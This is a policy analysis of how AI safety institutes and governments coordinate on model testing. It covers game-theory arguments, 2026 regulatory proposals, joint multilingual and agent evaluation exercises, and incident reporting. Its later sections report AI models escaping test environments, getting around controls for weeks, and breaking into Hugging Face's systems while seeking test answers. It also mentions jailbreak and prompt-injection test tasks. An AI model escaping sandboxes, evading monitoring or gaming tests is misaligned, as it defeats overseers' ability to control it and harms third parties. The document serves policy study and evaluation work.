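The premise about agreement on methods holds for one kind of agreement but not another, as two games illustrate. A game here is a simplified situation in which each side's result depends on both sides' choices. The first number in each cell is the result for the player who chooses the row, and higher numbers are better.

In the first game, the Canadian and South Korean institutes each choose a format for recording test results. If they choose the same one, they can compare results and pool their work.

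| | South Korea uses format A | South Korea uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada uses format A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Canada uses format B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Canada and South Korea have agreed on A. If either switches to B alone, its result falls from 3 to 1. Neither has any reason to break the agreement, so nobody has to police it. Game theorists call this a coordination game. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by switching alone, and this game has two (both use A, or both use B).

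A stable choice of format isn't necessarily the best one, though. Suppose someone improves format B, so that both institutes would get 4 if they both used it. An institute that switches alone still gets 1, so Canada should switch only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that South Korea will too. Two institutes that never talk could therefore stay with the worse format for years. A regular meeting would solve this without any need for a legal penalty, because each institute could tell the other that it was about to switch and would have every reason to follow through.

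In the second game, two developers each have a model almost ready for release, and each has found a flaw that will take three months to fix. They agree to delay release.

| | Developer 2 delays | Developer 2 releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer 1 releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Developer 2 keeps its promise to delay, Developer 1 gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If Developer 2 breaks its promise, Developer 1 gets 1 by delaying and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better in both cases, and Developer 2 has the same payoffs. So both release and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping their promises. This is the prisoner's dilemma. More talk does not solve it, because a developer that intends to release also has a reason to promise that it won't.

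A developer gains 1 by releasing a flawed model, whatever the other developer does, so a penalty greater than 1 makes delay the better choice if it is certain to be imposed. If a regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 2.

Repetition is one of two things that could make the agreement hold without a law. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each will stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round more than half as much as the one before, the later losses outweigh the gain. A platform could help, because the threat works only if each developer can tell when the other has released a flawed model, and shared tests make that easier. But a developer that expects the next model to give it a permanent lead will not care much about later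 rounds.

The other possibility is that the numbers are wrong. If hospitals stopped buying from a developer that had released a flawed model, releasing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4, and then neither developer would want to break an agreement to delay. Customers are most likely to stop buying when they suffer from the flaw themselves and can trace the damage to its source, and much less likely to when the flaw helps a stranger attack someone who never bought the product.

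### What other regulatory networks could manage

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the international law scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier examines networks in which national officials cooperate directly, without a treaty, on banking, securities and competition policy. His conclusions fit the two games well. Such networks work best when members mainly need to coordinate. They have much more trouble when an agreement creates winners and losers, or when members would gain by not complying, because the networks have few means of monitoring members or enforcing the agreement. Verdier also stresses that officials answer to their own governments and voters. A banking regulator may sincerely want common rules on how much capital banks must hold, and still come under pressure to interpret them leniently for domestic banks.

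This matters for the Network because its members are governments, not developers. Governments can face the second game, the prisoner's dilemma, just as companies do. A government whose companies lead the market loses more from a delay than one that has no such companies, and it may suspect that a rival government will let its own developers go ahead.

If Verdier is right, the Network should find it easy to agree on how to report uncertainty and very hard to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. The eight points agreed so far include no threshold for release, which fits his theory but supports it only weakly, because there is no sign that the members have tried to agree on one.

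### How far the four premises reach

The premises imply that institutes which already want to test models, and have access to them, can test more models and compare the results better by sharing methods than by working alone. They can also update those methods faster than a legislature could, and their agreements on format will last without penalties for breaking them.

The argument gives developers no reason to hand over a model, report its most damaging flaw or delay a profitable release. It also doesn't show that binding rules would do harm. The point about speed is an objection only to laws that prescribe a particular test, and the point about candour is an objection only to laws that punish people for speaking up. A legislator could consistently accept all four premises and still vote for mandatory testing.

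Belfield wants both. He proposes that, at first, companies should have to notify their government before the largest training runs and share their own test results. Later, independent bodies such as the safety institutes would also run tests, and regulators could eventually refuse to authorise a release if the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe. Internationally, he suggests that the network of institutes could grow into an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. States would have a reason to accept its monitoring because only those that complied could import the most advanced chips. The plan depends on his assumption that progress will continue to require enormous amounts of computing power. If developers learned to train dangerous models with much less, access to chips would be a much weaker incentive.

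### The Call for Control

In September 2026 a large group of governments asked for something close to the first steps of this plan. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, began as an initiative of the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three demands:

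- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

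The first list of signatories had 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the Commission, Kenya and Singapore. The other five (France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) were not on the first list. So half the members of the leading voluntary network have said publicly that testing before release should be mandatory, and they evidently think this is compatible with belonging to the network.

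But the leaders' appeal uses the word "mandatory" in its demand to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on themselves. The leaders did not promise to pass any law, and they asked UN members only to "explore" the international institution. The appeal is also not binding, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds.

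Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the whole approach. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the US to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. In terms of the second game, he is saying that the penalty already exists and nobody is applying it. His argument is most persuasive for Europe, where the Commission can act against any developer that sells there, wherever it is based, and less persuasive for flaws that break no law until someone exploits them.

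### The American preference for voluntary accords

The US government has taken the opposite view. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump credited America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order tells agencies to set up a framework through which developers may give the government early access to their most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines for sale in the US. The final text rules this out. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or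 clearance before release.

On 29 September, eight days after the Call for Control, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises four layers of protection:

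1. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from both groups of checkers.

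The accord has substance because all of the companies accept outside assessment, and a board committee that receives a damning report will find it hard to claim later that it did not know. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing methodology, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests. The auditor then depends on the company's goodwill, as the safety institutes do, and outsiders may be unable to compare one company's clean report with another's. Shared test methods would make the reports easier to compare, and the regular meetings might eventually produce them. The accord also contains no penalty that would change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

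The accord's signatories accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Because the accord left that option open, Amodei, who had called for mandatory testing two years earlier, could sign it without changing his mind.

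Some members of Congress want to start writing rules into law now. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check for abilities that could aid serious cyberattacks or the use or development of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. As described there, the bill names the dangers and the deadline but doesn't specify any tests, much like the EU's law. Representative Josh Gottheimer, its Democratic sponsor, argues that private testing organisations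 lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill with sponsors from both parties, shows what a penalty might look like. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. When a company offers its system to others, the bill applies only if the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum ordinary penalty would exceed the revenue of a system just above that threshold. But if a system earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the company might find even the emergency penalty worth paying.

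It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but also finds that divided government makes their scope and timing hard to predict. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats would control Congress from the new year, while Trump still resisted anything that might slow the industry and encouraged companies to regulate themselves.

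If the American AI Security Act did pass, it would also complicate matters for the Network, because it would give the reviews to the NSA rather than to CAISI, the American institute that belongs to the Network. The United States would then have the mandatory testing that the Network cannot provide, but an intelligence agency would run it and would have far less freedom to share its methods.

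## Making test results comparable across institutes

A test score depends partly on how an institute runs the test, so a gap between two institutes' scores is hard to interpret until they know what they did differently. This matters for a platform because the case for one depends on institutes learning from comparing their results.

### Six reasons for different scores

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes both run the hacking test described earlier. Their scores could differ because of:

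- the prompt, if one institute only tells the model to find the string and the other also advises it to plan first;
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next words;
- the tools, if one institute provides a command line and the other adds a way to run Python programs;
- the number of attempts, and how the institute combines them into a score;
- the language of the instructions;
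- the scorer, if one script accepts only the exact string and the other ignores a stray full stop.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score even if the model behaves identically. If a model succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts at an item, an institute that averages the attempts will report about 40 percent. An institute that counts the item as solved when any of ten attempts works has a 99 percent chance of recording a success, provided the attempts are independent. The average is more useful for predicting what happens when someone tries once, while the second figure is more realistic for an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

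### The pilot of November 2024

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. All three were mainly meant to improve methods, not to rate models.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
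| Subjects | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, jailbreaking, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept for the San Francisco meeting. The institutes chose a Meta model that anyone can download, so they did not have to negotiate access. They used three benchmarks (published collections of test items): GSM8K for school mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 for reading comprehension, and MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages. The American institute ran MMMLU and found that the model did much better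 in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot showed that joint testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise tested whether models handle harmful requests equally well in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the main part in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes began with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these into nine other languages, though not every language received the full set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, in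 slightly different computing environments.

A separate language model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and so did people at the institutes. According to the human judgements, one tested model responded acceptably 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of those prompts.

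The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in English. An institute that relied on it could have found a gap between Japanese and English caused by the judge rather than the model.

The judge most often erred by accepting responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the response encouraged the test.

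People can also apply different standards. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and culture that Hong Kong immigrants live with in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement.

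The institutes published the prompts, which makes the exercise easier to repeat, but they didn't reveal which model had which results. So somebody who repeats the test on Gemma 2 doesn't know whether to expect an average near 85 percent or near 74 percent. The main results also come from a single run per language, although a few trial runs in English and Japanese had been fairly consistent.

### Agents that commit fraud or leak information

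The third exercise moved from testing conversations to testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, and the UK led the part on hacking, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

For fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Singapore ran the main tests.

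Model A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and Model B about 23 percent. The two automated judges disagreed with human annotators even more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement probably rose because an agent's actions are harder to judge than a written answer. But after feedback from the second exercise, the organisers had also begun to keep the automated verdicts off the main annotation sheet. If the earlier annotators could see those verdicts, they may have agreed with them too readily.

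A pass could also mean that an agent was incompetent. Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team found that the models often could not use the translated tools well enough to complete a harmful task. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Some of the translated tools were also faulty. For instance, a translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up.

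The institutes did not even agree on the English result. The Canadian section of the report gives Model A a pass rate of 57.1 percent in English, and the French section gives 60 percent. Neither section explains the difference. One institute may have left out tasks that the annotators could not classify, but this is a guess. Dropping eight of the 156 tasks from the total would raise the rate from 57.1 to 60 percent.

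France and South Korea also ran their own variations. France rewrote the judge's instructions, which had required it to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew. South Korea varied the temperature for Model A, which made no significant difference, and compared larger and smaller versions of other models. The larger versions were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks that the Korean team couldn't fully explain.

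### What changed the hacking scores

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two openly released models, E and F. The tests used 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden string. All three institutes started with the same baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes). Each institute then varied different settings.

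The choice of puzzle collection affected scores most. In one set of runs, Model E averaged 67.5 percent on InterCode and 10.5 percent on Cybench. Two institutes that report a "hacking score" for the same model without naming the collection could therefore differ by more than 50 points.

Other effects were less predictable. Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench produced almost no extra successes, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts, because it used many of its tokens on repetition. Removing the tool for running Python programs also had little effect on success, because the models ran Python from the command line instead. But they used far more tokens. On InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many and Model F 120 times as many.

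Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced Model E's average InterCode score by about 39 percent but affected Model F much less. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because of two other settings, which kept Model F from choosing unlikely words even at a high temperature. Institutes that agree only on temperature may therefore still be testing with different amounts of randomness. (The report's closing summary says that Model F was the sensitive one, which contradicts its own detailed results.)

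The method of counting attempts also affected the results. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same with 45. All of these puzzles would count as solved if one success in ten attempts were enough.

Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of such faults appeared in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. The puzzles were still solvable, and a better model might have worked around the faults, but the test environment may have caused some of the gap between the two models.

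### Who ran the models

A joint exercise may not give every participant a result of its own. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models themselves. Canada and Kenya had no documented role in running models in any exercise, and Singapore ran the ten tasks that Kenya had written. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain this. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may omit some smaller contributions.

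The Canadian and Kenyan teams judged responses that Singapore had generated. They could discover that the automated judge was unreliable in their languages, but not that Singapore had used a faulty copy of the model, because everyone was working from the same responses. To check that, a second institute has to run the model itself, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise. Adan and colleagues recommend giving participants direct access to the models and letting each of them lead at least one part of an exercise.

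The hacking tests came closer to this, since three members ran them. But the main statistical analysis estimates the effects of models, puzzles and settings, not institutes, so it doesn't show how closely the three would agree if they used the same setup.

### From the purpose to a benchmark

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented in Seoul, covers existing tests that are scored automatically, often by another language model. A hospital might ask a third-party evaluator which of two models better answers nurses' questions about medicine doses.

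The evaluator first writes down the objective, which here is to help the hospital choose between the two models. Then she defines the construct, the ability she wants to measure. "Calculating the correct dose from a written prescription" is better than "medical knowledge" because it is specific enough to make clear that the test does not cover dangerous combinations of drugs. If the task involves both reading and arithmetic, she should measure them separately, or at least make sure that weak reading is not mistaken for weak arithmetic.

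Next she looks for a benchmark. The Network recommends reading some of the items to check whether they measure the construct. An excellent exam on the history of medicine could still be useless here. Difficulty matters too, because the test can't separate the two models if both score 99 percent. She should also consider how many items there are, whether human scores exist for comparison, what the test will cost, and whether the models may have seen the items in training.

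Finally, she has to decide whether automatic scoring is suitable. A script can easily check a dose in milligrams, but not whether an explanation would confuse a tired nurse. The Network warns that evaluators may measure whatever a machine can score most easily. If a language model does the scoring, evaluators should compare its scores with human ones on a representative sample. The joint exercises suggest that this sample should include every language in the test, because a model that scores answers accurately in English may do badly in Telugu.

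### The same scoring, but not always the same prompt

The evaluator then writes the test protocol. The Network distinguishes between scoring the outputs and generating them. Scoring should always be comparable, so the same grader applies the same criteria to both models' answers. How strictly the evaluator should standardise the prompts and settings used to generate the outputs depends on the purpose.

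A hospital that is choosing between two models and will use one fixed prompt with whichever it buys should test both with that prompt. A government testing whether either model could help a poisoner calculate a lethal dose should instead give each model the prompt and settings that bring out its best performance, and score both the same way. A shared prompt that works well for one model but poorly for the other would make the second look safer than it is.

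The rule is sensible, but it can't ensure that institutes put equal effort into elicitation for each model. If an institute spends a month improving the prompt for one model and an afternoon on the prompt for another, part of the difference in scores comes from that unequal effort. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Other institutes can then see the imbalance, but they would have to do more testing to correct it.

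Elicitation creates another risk. An evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions will probably find one that happens to suit those questions and will overestimate the model. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items is for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, is for choosing prompts and settings.
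3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20 to 30 percent, is only for the final score.

This protects against overfitting but makes the final score less precise. With 200 items, the evaluation set would contain only 40 to 60. If a model solved two thirds of 50 items, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, compared with less than 7 for all 200. The split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of items can keep a larger share for the final test.

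### Running and debugging the test

Before the full run, the evaluator labels the version of her code and tries it on a few items. She should then keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs and how the judge scored them, along with the model version, provider and settings, because nobody can locate errors from an average alone.

Debugging continues throughout the process. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and strange results, and look for cases where a model used a shortcut, such as searching for the answers online. They should also report any signs that a model detected that it was being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. If the scores are far from what the developer reported, the provider may be running a compressed or misconfigured copy of the model. Since answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, evaluators should run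 each item several times and report the uncertainty.

### What the document leaves out

The document does not cover:

- agents that use tools or carry out long tasks;
- tests of safeguards, including attempts to break them;
- propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- specialised abilities that only a human expert can assess;
- studies of whether a model helps people do something better than they could with, say, an internet search;
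- open-world evaluations, a newer type of test that takes place outside a fixed benchmark;
- the construction of new tests;
- the interpretation of results.

These exclusions cover the jailbreaking tests of the second exercise and all of the third, though the pilot's multiple-choice exam fits the document well. Starting with the simplest kind of test, which new evaluators will probably run first, is reasonable. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, although members said in 2024 that they would seek common ways to do so. Two institutes could follow every step, agree that a model scored 70 percent on a chemistry test, and still disagree about whether that score was alarming.

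For much of the detail, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to automated benchmark evaluations that also covers agents. The three principles behind the Network's advice on protocols, which are comparability, similarity to real use and cost control, also come from this draft. The two texts sometimes use different terms for the same thing, such as "capability elicitation" in the Network's text and "performance optimisation" in the American draft. In February 2026, NIST announced that the draft was open for public comment and that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The American institute thus had a strong influence on what the other nine accepted.

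### Inspect and Moonshot

Shared software removes some of the accidental differences in how institutes run tests. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, both send test items to a model, handle errors and record the results. They also come with many public benchmarks, so an evaluator doesn't have to program each one from scratch.

The main parts of a test in Inspect are a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the hacking test, the dataset would contain the instruction and the correct string. The solver would pass the instruction to the model, run its commands on the isolated network and stop after fifty. The scorer would compare the answer with the correct string. An institute could allow two hundred commands by changing one setting in the solver, without changing the scorer. This makes it easy to follow the Network's rule of keeping the scoring constant while the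 generation varies.

Moonshot works in a similar way. Its "recipes" each combine a dataset with a way of measuring the answers, and its "cookbooks" are collections of recipes. Singapore used Moonshot to run the multilingual tests and the fraud and leakage tests, and shared the datasets and measures from the multilingual exercise through Moonshot.

Institutes that run the same software can still get different results, because two companies may offer the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or one may compress it to save money. Institutes that share software also share its mistakes, such as the wrong file name in the hacking exercise.

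### Why totals are not enough

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 200 items, all reserved for the final evaluation. The first reports a success rate of 62 percent and the second 70 percent. If they share only these totals, they have to treat the results as independent samples. The average success rate is 66 percent, so the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 × (1/200 + 1/200), or about 4.7 percentage points. The 8-point gap is about 1.7 times the standard error. Statisticians call this ratio *z* and usually want at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as more than chance, so the result is inconclusive.

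Now suppose the institutes also share which items the model solved:

| | Solved in the second run | Not solved in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in the first run** | 116 | 8 |
| **Not solved in the first run** | 24 | 52 |

The runs agree on 168 items, so only the other 32 can help show which setup is better. The model succeeded on 24 of these only in the second run and on 8 only in the first. If the two setups were equally good, the 32 items should split roughly in half. McNemar's test, a paired test, divides the difference between 24 and 8 by the square root of 32, which gives a *z* of about 2.8. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 200 comparisons, which is evidence of a difference that the totals alone did not show.

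Item-level results can also make a difference look less convincing. If 68 items were solved only in the second run and 52 only in the first, the totals would be the same, but *z* would be about 1.5, which is even weaker evidence than the first calculation gave.

Since both institutes tested the same model, a real difference must come from how they tested it. They can look for the cause in the 24 items. If most of these involve long calculations and only the second institute gave the model a calculator, the calculator probably explains the difference. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should keep the records needed for this comparison, but keeping them doesn't oblige anyone to share them. For the calculation, the institutes would only need to share a list of item numbers with a 1 or 0 beside each. They wouldn't have to publish the questions, which could spoil the test for later models.

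## Sharing safety protocols and warnings of incidents

A platform that works well for sharing methods may still be bad at passing on warnings. Two institutes can wait a month after running a test to compare their results item by item and lose very little. But if one of them discovers that the test's supposedly isolated network has a live connection to the internet, the other needs to hear about it the same day.

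### Three kinds of safety protocol

People use the term "safety protocol" for at least three things. For the hacking test described earlier, they would be:

- a framework for managing risk, in which the developer decides in advance how much hacking skill would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need (OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework);
- rules for running the test safely, such as who checks the network for open connections, who watches the model at work and who can stop it;
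- a procedure for warning others when something goes wrong, which settles whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

Several developers publish their frameworks, so anyone can read and copy them without joining a network. Rules for running tests safely, like test methods, stay useful for a long time. For example, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An institute that copied this rule a year later would benefit almost as much.

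A warning loses its value much faster than a test method, which still works on the next model if it arrives ten weeks late. Suppose four developers use the same faulty test network, and each has a 5 percent chance per week of a model getting out. One developer discovers the fault. If it warns the other three after a week, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of them has had an incident in the meantime. If it waits ten weeks, the chance is 79 percent, and the warning is mostly useful for explaining what has already happened.

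### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has an arrangement for sharing such information between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. There are six of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information in three categories:

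- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or weaknesses to corrupted training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, including clues to who is responsible;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, or the ability to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* adds that members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. If Microsoft told Meta about a new jailbreak, Meta could test its own models against it, train them to resist it or prepare for an attack, but it could not use the information in its advertising.

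After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. But the Forum does not say how many warnings members shared or how quickly they arrived, and it gives no specific example, so outsiders cannot check these claims. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to set up channels with governments. For now, the agreement excludes xAI, the Chinese developers, the safety institutes and the firms that test models commercially.

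The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in all directions and depends on trust. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. The Forum wants to keep the two separate, since companies would tell each other less if sharing information could trigger a legal duty to report. It also wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, with voluntary channels for near misses. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's own members would have to file the reports.

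### When the law requires a report

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think the existing definitions of a "critical safety incident" are much too narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define the term in the same way. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

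They applied this definition to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They concluded that OpenAI might have had no duty to report it, because nobody was hurt, it was unclear whether the models had deceived anyone, and it was hard to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's fuller account in August strengthens the case for a duty, because it describes models getting around controls for weeks, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Lawyers could still dispute whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Even when a duty exists, these laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

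Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover more incidents, including unexpected ones that reveal new abilities or security failures before anyone is hurt. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. This would also meet much of the Forum's objection, since a broad definition is a burden if every report takes a team a month, but not if the first notice is three sentences long. The Forum also worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, but a company can write such a notice before it knows the cause.

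### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has an older example of a safety warning that stayed within one company. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an unclear approach procedure near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines' crews were not told. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

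Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it. Its staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out alerts about hazards.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives pilots a good reason to report their mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns about the violation from someone else. The FAA can still record the violation, and this immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate breaches. Airlines have a separate legal duty to report accidents.

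The immunity is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots. A platform without a regulator has no penalty to waive. ASRS therefore supports the idea, raised earlier, that a law could be lenient with developers who report flaws and punish those who hide them, but it doesn't show that voluntary reporting would work as well on its own.

Copying ASRS would also be difficult because there are so few AI developers. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without names is anonymous. If one of six companies reported that its model had broken into a well-known website, a reader could probably guess which company it was. A safety institute without enforcement powers might take NASA's role, but it would have to rely more on discretion than on anonymity to protect the companies that report.

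### The incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In one test, which OpenAI was running itself, its models escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in by autonomous AI agents of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own models.

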